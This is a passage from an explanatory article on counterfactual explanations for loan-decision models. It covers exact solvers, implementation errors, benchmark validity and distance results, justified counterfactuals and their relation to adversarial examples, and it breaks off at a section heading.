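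A single query shows that the repayment of 4 fails. The repayment of 10 passes, but if the system returns its score, 0.4 suggests she may be repaying more than she needs to. The provider could then try smaller repayments, halving the range each time, and get close to 6 within a few queries. This removes excess along only one route. A raise of 15 is exactly on the boundary, so any smaller raise fails, but its cost is still 0.15 higher than that of a repayment of 6. To show that no lower-cost route exists, the provider has to account for every file it did not try.

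### How exact solvers rule out a cheaper answer

Exact solvers do this by analyzing whole groups of files at once. The provider writes the model, the effort each change takes and the permitted changes as mathematical constraints, and the solver searches for the file that satisfies them all with the least effort. Approval is one of the constraints, so a file the model would reject cannot be a solution.

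Mohammadi and colleagues encode neural networks as mixed-integer programs, which combine ordinary numbers with variables that must be whole. Write z for a ReLU unit's input and a for its output. If l and u are known lower and upper limits on z, with l negative and u positive, the encoding adds a switch δ that is either 0 or 1, and requires

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u × δ, a ≤ z − l × (1 − δ)

These conditions force a to equal z when δ is 1 and 0 when δ is 0. Once every switch has a value, the whole network is linear, and the file that requires the least change is easy to calculate.

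The second bank's model has only one unit, with z = 8 − debt. With the switch at 0, her debt stays at 8 or above, and the smallest change that gets approved is the raise of 15, at 0.75. With the switch at 1, her debt is at most 8, and the smallest is the repayment of 5.6, at 0.56. These two cases cover every file, so 0.56 is the minimum. Gradient descent missed it because it searched only the case in which it started.

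Twenty units have more than a million combinations of switch settings. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. They calculate a lower limit on the change that a whole group of settings would require, and discard the group if that limit is above the change required by the best file found so far. Mohammadi and colleagues also start with very small changes and double the range until they find a counterfactual, then narrow the range. When changes are limited to 0.3, for example, the applicant can't get her debt below 9, so the second bank's ReLU unit must be off and the solver doesn't have to consider the case where it's on.

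These savings matter in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues report that an earlier logic-based solver might never finish on a network of about 20 neurons. Their own programs handled networks of that size faster than DiCE, a popular gradient-based method, and found closer counterfactuals. But DiCE scaled better to larger networks, where numerical errors in the solver they relied on could also make their programs miss a counterfactual or return one that was too distant. Even an exact method's answer is therefore worth checking with a query to the model.

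Tree models need a different encoding. A single tree is easy, because a program can find the file that reaches each leaf (the endpoint of a path through the tree) with the smallest change, then pick the best. A forest is harder because the file has to follow a consistent path through every tree. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) divides each numerical feature into intervals at the thresholds that the trees use. Two values in the same interval take the same branch at every split, so the solver only has to choose one interval per feature. It must also select exactly one leaf per tree, consistent with those intervals, so that the leaves' combined scores favour the desired decision. The distance to an interval is the smallest change that moves the person into it.

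*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) had already shown that integer programming could find optimal counterfactuals for large forests within seconds. Khouna and colleagues' solver is faster still. On forests of 100 trees in which each tree contributes a confidence score, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets. When the results also had to be plausible, the median ranged from 9.3 to 43.4 seconds. Searches took longer with more or deeper trees, and each search was limited to 15 minutes. According to Khouna and colleagues, the counterfactuals that heuristic methods find for tree ensembles regularly require far more change than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as much.

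A solver of this kind is useful even if it runs out of time, because it keeps the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the effort any counterfactual would require. If the best one requires an effort of 0.70 and the lower bound is 0.55, the provider knows that the advice requires at most 0.15 more effort than necessary.

The guarantee depends on what the solver minimises. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses logic to find a set of features to change, none of which can be left out. The method succeeded on all 3,755 predictions tested, for both boosted trees and small neural networks, with median times of half a second or less. But in the loan example, a raise of 15 and a repayment of 6 each meet that standard, and so does a raise of 100, so a further step is needed to reduce the size of the change. When the search had to find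 every file that changed the fewest features, it exceeded its five-minute limit in 428 cases on the tree models.

Theory suggests that no encoding will remove the difficulty entirely. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* lists fast exact methods for single trees and perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, but not for ReLU networks or forests. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm for ReLU networks or forests with yes-or-no inputs can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective. These worst-case results leave open how hard the search is for typical loan models. The paper suggests that in many applications it may be reasonable to accept a good-enough counterfactual. Extra requirements can make the search harder. *Realistic Counterfactual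 Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), which uses rules about a database to exclude unrealistic results, found that a plain constraint solver didn't scale and that its method needed dedicated optimisations.

### Errors outside the search

Even when a search finds the right file, the applicant can get the wrong advice if software or staff alter the file afterwards or if the search began with the wrong data.

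Categories are a common source of trouble. A person's contract is either permanent or temporary, but gradient methods need quantities that they can vary smoothly, so they may treat "permanent" as a number between 0 and 1 and round it at the end. Suppose the example bank adds 0.5 to the score for a permanent contract, and the applicant has a temporary one. She still scores −0.6. A search stops at a repayment of 4 and a "permanent" value of 0.4, which scores

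−0.6 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0

Rounding turns 0.4 into 0, so the advice is to repay 4 and keep the temporary contract. If she follows it, her real score is −0.2 and the bank refuses her.

Rounding can also make the advice require more than necessary. If the search stops at a repayment of 3 and a value of 0.6, the score is again 0. The value then rounds up to 1, and the advice is to repay 3 and get a permanent contract, which scores 0.2. With that contract, a repayment of 1 would have been enough. If the model accepts fractions, it would approve both fractional files when queried before rounding. Querying it after rounding reveals the refusal but not the unnecessary repayment of 2. Exact solvers avoid the problem by requiring exactly one category from the start.

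Numerical features go through conversions too. Furman and colleagues scale numbers to between 0 and 1 for their benchmark, and their library reverses each step to recover a real file. A mistake in the reversal changes the advice. If the bank's software divides incomes by 200 and the explainer multiplies by 180 to reverse this, an income of 55 becomes 49.5. With a debt of 12, an income of 49.5 scores −0.22. One query in the bank's own units would reveal the error.

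Simplifying the advice carries a similar risk. Suppose the search recommends earning 1 more and repaying 5.6, which together give a score of 0. If the provider drops the small raise to keep the message short, an applicant who follows the advice scores −0.04. The provider therefore has to query the model on the advice as the applicant will read it.

Sometimes an input is missing a value and the software fills the gap with a guess. Leofante and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts any pair of numbers adding up to at least 4. The true input is (1, 1), but the first number is missing and the software guesses 2. Adding 1 to the second number appears to be enough, because 2 + 2 = 4, but the true total is only 3. In their tests, a change that worked on the filled-in input often failed on the true input. Methods designed to tolerate changes in the model did better but still failed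 in many cases.

Leofante and colleagues mainly have physical systems such as power plants in mind, and they note that a lender may be unable to decide on an incomplete application. A lender that fills the gaps and decides anyway would face the same problem. Suppose it guesses that the applicant's debt is 10 when it is 12. The explainer's advice is to repay 4, which leaves her with a debt of 8 and a score of −0.2. If the advice had been to reduce her debt to 6, she would have succeeded, although she would have had to repay 6 instead of 4. Stating a target doesn't help if the advice concerns a different feature, such as income. An income of 50 is enough with a debt of 10, but with her actual debt it scores −0.2. In each case, the deployed system would approve the changed application with the guessed debt, so a query exposes the error only if it contains her true debt.

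The model may be only one part of the system that makes the decision. If the bank becomes more cautious and requires a score of 0.1, every counterfactual at a score of 0 fails. If it refuses anyone with a debt above 10, the raise of 15 fails whatever the model's score. One query to the deployed system would reveal either problem, but queries to the model alone would miss both. Extra rules can also make approval easier. Suppose the bank accepts any existing customer who earns at least 50. The applicant is an existing customer, so she now needs a raise of only 10, at a cost of 0.50. An explainer that has only the model will still recommend repaying 6, and the deployed system will approve that file without revealing the lower-cost option.

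## How often do counterfactuals fail, and how much unnecessary change do they ask for?

Measured failure rates run from zero to 100%, depending on the method, the model and what counts as a failure. In the broadest test, Recourse Bench, Ahmed and colleagues ran 27 methods on four standard datasets: Adult (who earns a high income), COMPAS (who reoffends), Credit (who defaults on a loan) and Boston Housing (house prices). For each combination of method, model and dataset, they drew up to 50 cases that the model had rejected and counted how many counterfactuals received the desired decision.

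### Linear models and neural networks

On COMPAS, 18 of the 22 methods that ran on a linear model succeeded every time. On a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, only 10 of 25 did. Several methods gave much less reliable advice on the network, although it predicted reoffending only slightly better than the linear model, with an accuracy of 69.4% against 66.9%.

| Method | Linear model | Neural network | Neural network, mean of four repeat samples |
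|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' gradient search | 100% | 74% | 87.5% |
| CFVAE, a generative model trained to write counterfactuals | 100% | 38% | 77% |
| LARR, which relies on a linear surrogate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravitational, which pulls people towards the centre of the desired class | 10% | 80% | 80.5% |
| Growing Spheres, a random search that widens its range | 100% | 100% | 100% |

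The last column comes from a stability check in which Ahmed and colleagues drew four new samples of people. CFVAE's success rate doubled, and its new average is about twelve standard deviations from the original figure, though they describe the variation as minor. The average distance of DiCE's counterfactuals tripled on the same network, from 0.438 to 1.331. Sampling chance can't easily explain gaps that large, so some setting probably differed between the two runs. The 38% is therefore uncertain, but LARR failed completely on this network again. LARR did better on the other networks, with success rates of 72% on Adult, 78% on Credit and 100% on Boston Housing.

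Small samples add more uncertainty. With 50 cases, a measured rate of 74% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 84%. Even if all 50 cases succeed, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%.

Bent boundaries explain only part of the failures, since Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded in 68% of cases on the linear model for Adult, where the boundary is straight. The settings are a likelier cause there, because Ahmed and colleagues used published defaults and did not tune each method for each dataset. They also had no original code for this method, so they wrote their own version and checked on a small artificial problem that it could cross the boundary. For APAS, a method that looks for counterfactuals likely to stay valid if the model changes, they could compare 58 figures with the original publication, and 57 agreed to within 15%.

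Tuning does not always make the search reliable either. When Leofante and colleagues varied the settings of the same gradient search, it did well on data about concrete even with nearly all the weight on keeping changes small, but it remained unreliable on data from a power plant. In one test, the success rate stayed at about 80% even when the search ignored the size of the change.

Nine methods in Recourse Bench succeeded in every case on the neural networks for all four datasets, and all nine explain a model after it has been trained. One of them, ArgEnsemble, took about a second per batch of 50. These results suggest that explaining a model after training does not by itself make advice invalid, and that some methods fail because their searches are poor or poorly set up.

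### Failures that drop out of the averages

Recourse Bench calculates validity as the number of successes divided by the number of people, so advice that the model rejects lowers a method's score as much as no advice at all. But an applicant who follows wrong advice could save for two years and still be turned down, while an applicant who receives none lacks a plan but isn't misled. A lender can avoid sending wrong advice by checking it against the model first, though applicants whose advice fails the check would then receive none.

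The published formulas for distance and for the number of changed features also divide by everyone in the sample, but the results look like averages over successes only. CFVAE succeeded for 19 of the 50 people on the COMPAS network, and its reported average number of changed features is 3.474. An average over all 50 people would be a multiple of 0.02, which 3.474 is not, whereas 66 changes among 19 people give an average that rounds to 3.474.

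Such averages can make a method that fails often look better than it is, because the people it fails for may be the ones who need the largest changes. On the COMPAS network, Wachter and colleagues' gradient search has an average distance of 0.070, against 0.216 for CoGS, which succeeded every time. On the linear model, where both methods succeeded every time, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.162 and 0.169. In the repeat samples on the network, the gradient search succeeded more often, and its average distance rose to 0.119.

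Some of the successes would also be useless as recourse, because no applicant could follow them exactly. In the Credit setup, sex and age group are designated as fixed, and the model receives 20 features. RBR, which also had a perfect record, changed an average of exactly 20 features on the Credit network, so it must have altered sex and age group in every case, if only slightly.

### A more favourable benchmark

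Furman and colleagues report much better results from CEL. They plot seven methods for individual cases on seven classification datasets, and most of the methods succeeded every time. The exceptions were CADEX, which had moderate success on data that mix numbers and categories, and a method by Artelt and Hammer, whose results varied widely.

The two benchmarks conflict less than these summaries suggest, since only two of those seven methods, DiCE and C-CHVAE (which searches with a generative model), are also in Recourse Bench. Both succeeded in every case in Recourse Bench, on linear models and neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues had found a similar result for DiCE on a smaller network trained on Adult, where it failed to offer an explanation for 2 of 500 people. Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, which accounts for some of the worst figures in Recourse Bench, is not one of the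 seven.

The researchers also calculate validity differently. In CEL, validity is the success rate among the counterfactuals that a method generates, and coverage separately measures how many people get one. If a method generates counterfactuals for 60 out of 100 people and every counterfactual succeeds, its validity is 100% by CEL's definition and 60% by Recourse Bench's. Furman and colleagues also average their results over logistic regression (a linear model) and a neural network, so a method that succeeded every time on the first and 74% of the time on the second would score 87%.

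Studies disagree about how close C-CHVAE's counterfactuals are to the original inputs. Furman and colleagues place it among the methods with the closest counterfactuals and say that its results match the data well. In Recourse Bench, its counterfactuals on Adult and Credit are among the most distant and lie far from real records. The two studies use different datasets, distance measures and implementations, and the published figures don't show which difference is responsible. A lender choosing a method would have to test it on its own model.

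CEL also covers methods that give everyone the same instruction, which is a harder task. AReS, which looks for fixed changes that work across a whole population, succeeded for only 17% of people on Adult. GLOBE-CE, which keeps the direction of the change the same for everyone but lets its size vary, nearly always succeeded. In the loan example, "repay 6" would not be enough for anyone who needs to repay 7, but "reduce your debt until you qualify" could still work for them.

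### Advice based on incomplete records

Both benchmarks give the explainer a complete and correct record, whereas Leofante and colleagues tested records with missing values. They took 100 cases from each of four datasets with 4 to 11 numerical features, deleted one, two or three values at random from every record, and filled the gaps in three common ways. Ten methods then produced counterfactuals for the filled-in records. They applied the recommended changes to the true records and ran the model again.

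On the filled-in records, every method succeeded every time except the gradient search, which averaged 84.6%. On the true records, the picture was much worse:

| Missing values per record | Ordinary methods, median success | Robust methods, median success |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| Three | 58.9% | 70.3% |

Robust methods look for counterfactuals that stay valid when something, usually the model, changes slightly. Leofante and colleagues guessed that this robustness would also protect against errors in the record, and it did to some extent. With a single missing value, typical advice from an ordinary method failed more than a quarter of the time.

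The method used to fill in missing values made a large difference. On the power plant data with two values missing, APAS succeeded 71% of the time when the values were filled in from similar records, and 35% when they were replaced with the feature's average. The plant's model has only four inputs, so two missing values remove half of them, and these rates can't be applied to a loan file with dozens of fields and one missing value. Leofante and colleagues also sought changes in both directions, including from the favourable class to the unfavourable one, so not every case resembles a refused applicant.

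### Distance above the proven minimum

Recourse Bench allows only a rough comparison of unnecessary change, because it does not calculate the minimum distance for each person. On the Credit network, APAS and C-CHVAE both succeeded for all 50 people, so their average distances include everyone. Those averages were 0.159 for APAS and 2.110 for C-CHVAE, on features that Ahmed and colleagues had scaled to between 0 and 1.

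If APAS made only permitted changes, the smallest change needed averages at most 0.159, so at least 1.951 of C-CHVAE's average distance was unnecessary. But APAS may have made changes that weren't permitted, since the overview of methods does not list it among those that can keep features fixed. EMC-COLS can keep them fixed, and it also succeeded every time, with an average distance of 0.521, about a quarter of C-CHVAE's.

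Tree ensembles allow a more exact answer. Parmentier and Vidal compared their exact solver with feature tweaking, a 2017 heuristic that works tree by tree. They tested both on forests of 100 trees, with 20 rejected cases per dataset. They then divided the total distance of the heuristic's counterfactuals by the total for the proven optima. The last column below converts that ratio into the excess share of the heuristic's distance.

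| Dataset | Heuristic's distance as a multiple of the minimum | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|
| Online News | 31.7 | 97% |
| Adult | 15.9 | 94% |
| Credit Card Default | 10.2 | 90% |
| German Credit | 4.8 | 79% |
| COMPAS | 4.5 | 78% |
| Phishing | 1.4 | 29% |
| Spambase | No valid counterfactual found | – |
| Students Performance | No valid counterfactual found | – |

A large multiple can exaggerate the harm when the minimum cost is small. In a second experiment by Parmentier and Vidal, the average minimum cost was 0.01 on Online News and 0.78 on Phishing. Going by these averages, 31.7 times the minimum on Online News and 1.4 times the minimum on Phishing both add roughly 0.3.

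The heuristic was also no faster. It took between 3 and 29 seconds per explanation on the datasets where it found answers, while the exact solver took 3 seconds or less on all eight. Similarly, Karimi and colleagues could often stop their own solver early and still get a closer counterfactual than rival methods in less computing time, although a full run took longer.

Feature tweaking also shows how hard it is to judge unnecessary change from a success rate. In Recourse Bench, it succeeded for every person on the random forests for all four datasets, including Adult. Those forests were deeper than Parmentier and Vidal's, so their multiple of 15.9 may not apply, but a lender who saw only the perfect score would have no reason to look for advice that was easier to follow. On Credit, feature tweaking took more than 11 hours to explain 50 cases.

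These comparisons cover only one old heuristic and a few early competing methods. They don't show how far the better methods are from the minimum change on neural networks of realistic size, which are hard for exact solvers.

### What the extra distance buys

Some methods ask for larger changes on purpose, because the nearest approved file may look like no real person's. Recourse Bench measures this by the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest records in the training data. All the methods below succeeded every time on the Credit network:

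| Method | Distance from the person | Distance from the nearest records |
|---|---|---|
| APAS | 0.159 | 0.211 |
| ArgEnsemble | 0.514 | 0.153 |
| ProPlace | 0.646 | 0.128 |
| CFVAE | 1.998 | 0.037 |
| C-CHVAE | 2.110 | 0.903 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.797 | 1.229 |

For the first four methods, a longer move ends closer to real data. Going from ProPlace to CFVAE is of doubtful benefit, though, since it triples the distance moved to end only 0.09 closer. C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres require about as much change as CFVAE but end much further from real records than APAS does, so by this measure people gain nothing from the extra effort. The measure is crude, however, because its formula accepts neighbours from either class, so a counterfactual could score well by resembling people who defaulted.

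Heuristics can change a record more than necessary to make it plausible, so the effect of requiring plausibility is clearer when a solver finds the smallest possible change both with and without the requirement. Parmentier and Vidal made this comparison, using an isolation forest to judge plausibility. An isolation forest is a set of random trees that identifies unusual records by how few splits it takes to separate them from the rest. Each counterfactual had to look typical of the desired class, by a standard that 90% of that class's training records meet. With this requirement, the average minimum change rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on Credit Card Default, from 0.09 to 1.13 on German Credit, and from 0.21 to 0.40 on Adult. It stayed at 0.01 on Online News, where the nearest counterfactuals were all plausible already.

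If the lender permits only plausible applications, all of the extra 0.53 on Credit Card Default is necessary. Parmentier and Vidal argue that there is no trade-off here, because a misleading target doesn't help anyone reach a goal and may cause further losses. An applicant who only wants the loan might disagree, provided the bank's model would approve her.

Estimates of how often the nearest counterfactual is implausible vary widely. Khouna and colleagues applied an isolation forest to counterfactuals proven optimal and found that 96% were plausible on Adult but only 18% on Seeds, a small dataset about wheat. On Credit Card Default, they found that 70% were plausible, while Parmentier and Vidal found that none of their 20 were. Both studies used forests of 100 trees and set their detectors to flag 10% of the training records, so fairly small differences in setup seem to matter a lot.

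Extra distance can also buy protection against errors. The tests with missing values by Leofante and colleagues show what it costs. The figures below are for the concrete data with two missing values, which the researchers estimated from the values that remained:

| Method | Distance from the true record | Success on the true record |
|---|---|---|
| MCE, an exact search for the nearest counterfactual | 0.35 | 53% |
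| ARMIN, which requires success under several possible fillings | 0.31 | 79% |
| ProPlace, a robust method that also seeks plausibility | 0.56 | 85% |
| STCE, a robust method designed for retraining | 0.73 | 93% |
| BLS, a search along a line to a randomly chosen record | 1.03 | 66% |

Moving from MCE to STCE doubles the distance and reduces the failure rate from 47% to 7%, a trade-off many applicants would accept. BLS requires still more change and fails about a third of the time, because a long move towards a random record may not add much margin where the error lies. ARMIN has a shorter distance and a lower failure rate than MCE. It can improve on MCE's distance, even though MCE uses an exact solver, because MCE minimises the distance from the filled-in record and the table measures the distance from the true one. However, ARMIN's counterfactuals were the least plausible of any method's.

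### Distance and effort

All these distances measure changes in data, and few researchers have checked whether they also track what people have to do. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) cite a survey of more than 100 counterfactual methods, which found that only 21% had been tested with users. In their own experiment, they gave people a valid counterfactual with no unnecessary changes and examined how well they did with it.

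The participants played career counsellors to students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student was rated from 0 to 5 stars in each of four skills, and a linear model determined who got in. Participants chose up to four courses for the student, each worth one star, from a timetable covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was short of money and might otherwise have to drop out. The timetable was not an input to the model or the explainer.

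Some rejection letters contained a counterfactual, which the researchers found by searching every possible résumé for the nearest accepted one. Others contained reason codes, a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most, with no target. The researchers also varied the timetable. In half of the tasks, the student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three, although another combination would have got the student accepted after two.

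| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable fits the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable conflicts with the advice | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The results cover the 100 participants who passed the attention checks, and the semesters count only successful applications. When the timetable fitted, the counterfactual was slightly quicker. When it didn't, most participants followed the counterfactual anyway, and their students took almost half a semester longer on average than those whose counsellors had seen only the ranking. The faster combination needed at most one course more than the minimum, so it would have scored the same as the counterfactual or slightly worse on a measure based on stars.

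More than a fifth of the applications failed, even though the counterfactual was always valid and anyone who followed it exactly would have been accepted. To save time, some participants followed it only in part and made up the difference with other courses. Validity in a benchmark rests on the assumption that people follow the advice exactly.

Upadhyay and colleagues later showed participants two counterfactuals at once, which raised the acceptance rate. But when the timetable conflicted, the students still took longer than with reason codes. Yet participants preferred the single counterfactual to reason codes by 74% to 26%, so satisfaction surveys would not have revealed the problem.

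The experiment shows that the nearest counterfactual can lead people to a slower route, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The résumés were artificial, the researchers designed the timetable to create the conflict, and the counsellors could earn a few cents more for a better plan. But the same conflict can arise in ordinary situations. If the loan applicant already has a job offer at the higher salary and no savings, the raise of 15 is easier for her than the repayment of 6, even though it is the larger change, and a bank that knows only her income and debt has no way to know this.

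The failure rates and distances in these studies come from models that researchers trained or built using public or invented data. None of the studies follows real applicants who received advice from a lender, acted on it and applied again. Upadhyay and colleagues note that credit scorers already widely use reason codes, which are hard to test for validity because they don't guarantee that any particular change will be enough. To measure how often recourse fails in practice, a lender would have to record what it advised, what the applicant changed and whether the second application succeeded.

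## Can a valid counterfactual depend on a quirk of the trained model?

Judging a counterfactual by validity and cost assumes that the model's approval is good evidence the applicant would repay. In the random-forest version of the loan example, approval may be weak evidence. The forest approves a small range of applicants, with incomes of 42 to 44 and debts of 11 to 13, but the bank has never had an applicant in that range and so has no record of one repaying a loan. Advice to earn 2 more leads into that range, yet it counts as valid and has no excess cost.

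The applicant gets her loan if the bank relies on the forest alone and her application falls inside the pocket. She may then struggle to repay, since the approval was no evidence that she could. A loan officer who reviews the forest's predictions might still refuse her, and the pocket may disappear when the bank retrains the forest.

### Justified counterfactuals

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel and colleagues proposed a way to tell such approvals from ordinary ones. They call a counterfactual e justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example a of the same predicted class, without leaving that class. Formally, for a classifier f, there must be a continuous function h with h(0) = a and h(1) = e, such that f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t between 0 and 1.

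Suppose the bank once lent to someone with income 41 and debt 5, who repaid. If the applicant pays off 6 of her debt, her file can change gradually into that borrower's, and the forest will approve every version along the way. If she earns 2 more instead, any gradual change from her new file to a past borrower's includes versions that the forest refuses.

Because nobody can query a model at every point on a path, Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of files, each within a small distance ε of the next, all of which must get the same prediction. Their test starts by finding the nearest correctly classified training example from the other class. For the loan applicant, that is the borrower with income 41 and debt 5, at a distance of 0.75, measured as before. The test draws many random files within that distance of the applicant, gets the model's prediction for each, and keeps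 the approved ones. A clustering algorithm then groups the files that chains can link, and the files in the borrower's group are justified.

Other groups may still connect to a borrower further away, so the test widens the search to the next nearest one, draws more files, and tries to extend the groups. It repeats this until each group has reached a real borrower or stopped growing. The pocket, which makes up about 24% of the approved files within 0.75 of the applicant, would stop growing almost at once. With too few random files, the test could miss a small pocket. If ε is too large, a chain can jump across a strip of refusals and make the pocket look justified.

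Laugel and colleagues ran the test on two simple datasets (iris flowers and artificial "half-moons") and two real ones (Boston house prices and recidivism). They used forests of 200 trees and, for the Boston data, also a support vector classifier, which draws a smoother boundary. They selected the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified and checked what three post-hoc methods returned for them.

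| Data and model | Cases with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average unjustified share nearby | Unjustified answers from the three methods, high-risk cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 30–37% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 17–33% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 0–16% |
| Boston, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 0–7% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 2–6% |

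The iris average of 0.05% is probably a misprint, since a single high-risk case in such a small dataset would have pushed it higher.

Laugel and colleagues conclude that the risk is high, but the last column is less alarming for the real datasets. On the recidivism data, unjustified counterfactuals were common near most people, yet the three methods rarely returned them, even in the high-risk cases. One method searches for the prediction in which the model is most confident, and Laugel and colleagues suggest this may take it past the pockets. None of the three was an exact solver, which would find the nearest pocket however small. This is early evidence from a few small datasets, and Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to later work.

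Overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of its training data, could make a valid counterfactual depend on a quirk of the model. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) hypothesises that as a model's training accuracy rises, more of its training examples will have a valid counterfactual close by. If so, some recourse requires only small changes because the model is badly fitted. But overfitting does not always produce unjustified counterfactuals. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training record, memorises its data completely. It still has no unjustified counterfactuals, because every point it labels connects directly to the record that supplied the label.

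### Connected to the data but far from it

Logistic regression passes the test for a different reason. Its boundary is straight, so a straight line between any two approved files never crosses it. The same holds for the original example bank, where a counterfactual can be justified without being plausible. An income of 300 with debts of 110 is justified, although no borrower has ever had that combination.

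In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel and colleagues treat closeness to real data as a separate requirement. They find the nearest correctly classified example of the counterfactual's class, then divide its distance from the counterfactual by its distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. On a two-feature version of the iris data, one method's counterfactual for a flower scored 0.82, about as close as real flowers are to each other, while another method's scored 12.98. With a differently tuned model, 17.8% of the counterfactuals failed the connection test.

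In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) also find, for images and text, that crossing the boundary isn't enough. They trained a linear classifier on the lists of numbers that large pretrained networks produce from images or text. They then moved each list towards the next most likely class, within a fixed distance, and recorded whether the prediction changed. They distinguish supported flips, which end near real examples of the new class, from unsupported flips, which end where such examples are sparse. Laugel and colleagues' test would miss this distinction, because a linear classifier's regions have no isolated pockets.

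How easily a prediction flips has little to do with accuracy. On handwritten digits, two of the networks differed by about 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the share of predictions that flipped. On chest X-rays, the gap in flips was 27 points. Because the same distance may not be equivalent in the numbers two networks produce, a second comparison is more convincing. Gemou and colleagues kept the network fixed and retrained only the linear classifier, which also changed the counterfactuals but left accuracy almost the same. A bank that chooses between two equally accurate models may therefore unknowingly be choosing how much of its advice will rest on real cases.

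### The relation to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, such as a picture of a turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Finding one involves the same optimisation problem that Wachter and colleagues' method solves, which balances keeping the change small against getting the chosen answer. They described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name.

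Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same result. Take a model that is linear near the person, with weights w, and measure distance by squared changes. Wachter and colleagues' search then changes the person's data by

(target score − current score) × w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how heavily distance counts. DeepFool, a standard attack, changes the data by

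−(current score) × w / ‖w‖²

With a target score of 0, the two formulas become identical as λ shrinks to zero. For the loan applicant, both give a raise of about 5.9 and a repayment of about 3.7. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that a second well-known attack also matches the counterfactual search under suitable settings. C-CHVAE has the same objective as an attack that searches with the same generative model, if C-CHVAE holds no features fixed.

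Counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks also give similar results on neural networks, which are not linear. Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked features by how much each method changed them. The rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' search and DeepFool was 0.97 on COMPAS and 0.93 on Adult, where 1 means identical rankings. For C-CHVAE and its matching attack, it was 1.00 and 0.98. The comparison let every feature change, including those a person can't alter, so the methods would differ more under the limits that recourse needs. It also shows only that the algorithms make similar changes, not that the model's predictions are wrong for people who make them.

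*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) takes misclassification as the main difference between the two. On this view, an adversarial example must get the wrong label, while a counterfactual may get a right or a wrong one. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because some images of a 9 look much like a given 3.

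A smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an attacker only needs an input that is close enough. Suppose a model ignores gender, but an explanation changes an applicant's gender as well as raising her income. The change in gender would look like part of the reason for the approval, but the closest counterfactual avoids this by leaving her gender unchanged.

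Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in meaning. People can understand "earn 5,000 more", but a list of altered pixels explains nothing to them. Freiesleben replies that researchers also attack models by changing meaningful features. In one of his examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. His criterion, whether the approval is correct, is more useful for recourse because it matters to both the bank and the borrower. It is also harder to apply, since nobody knows whether a hypothetical borrower would have repaid.

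A counterfactual can be unjustified without being adversarial in this sense, as the advice to earn 2 more would be if people with an income of 42 and a debt of 12 would repay, because the forest's guess would then be correct. Conversely, Laugel and colleagues mention unfinished experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to connect to training data. A lender that checks only for connection could accept such examples.

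The correct label matters most when a person makes the final decision. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) considers a bank where experts review the model's score and can overrule it. Adversarial advice, which exploits the model's mistakes, will change the prediction but fail to convince the experts. The paper therefore argues that recourse should change the true label as well as the prediction. In its experiments, the choice of model and distance measure often mattered more than whether the algorithm was designed for recourse or for attacks, and accurate, robust models led to less adversarial advice.

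### Should an explainer hide the model's oddities?

Many researchers respond by confining the explainer to realistic cases. Dandl and colleagues (2024), in *CountARFactuals*, say that counterfactuals must be plausible to guide people's actions or help them contest decisions. To ensure this, they use a type of random forest that learns what real data look like. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) goes further by treating a counterfactual that leaves the region of real data as an adversarial example, which provides no information about the concepts the model relies on.

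That goes too far for an auditor. The pocket at an income of 42 reveals little about how the forest classifies typical borrowers, but it shows that the forest approves some people for no good reason. An explainer confined to realistic files would recommend the repayment of 6, and the bank would never learn of the pocket. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, warns that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. A fully faithful explainer, however, would report the pocket to an applicant who can't safely use it.

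### ECCCo

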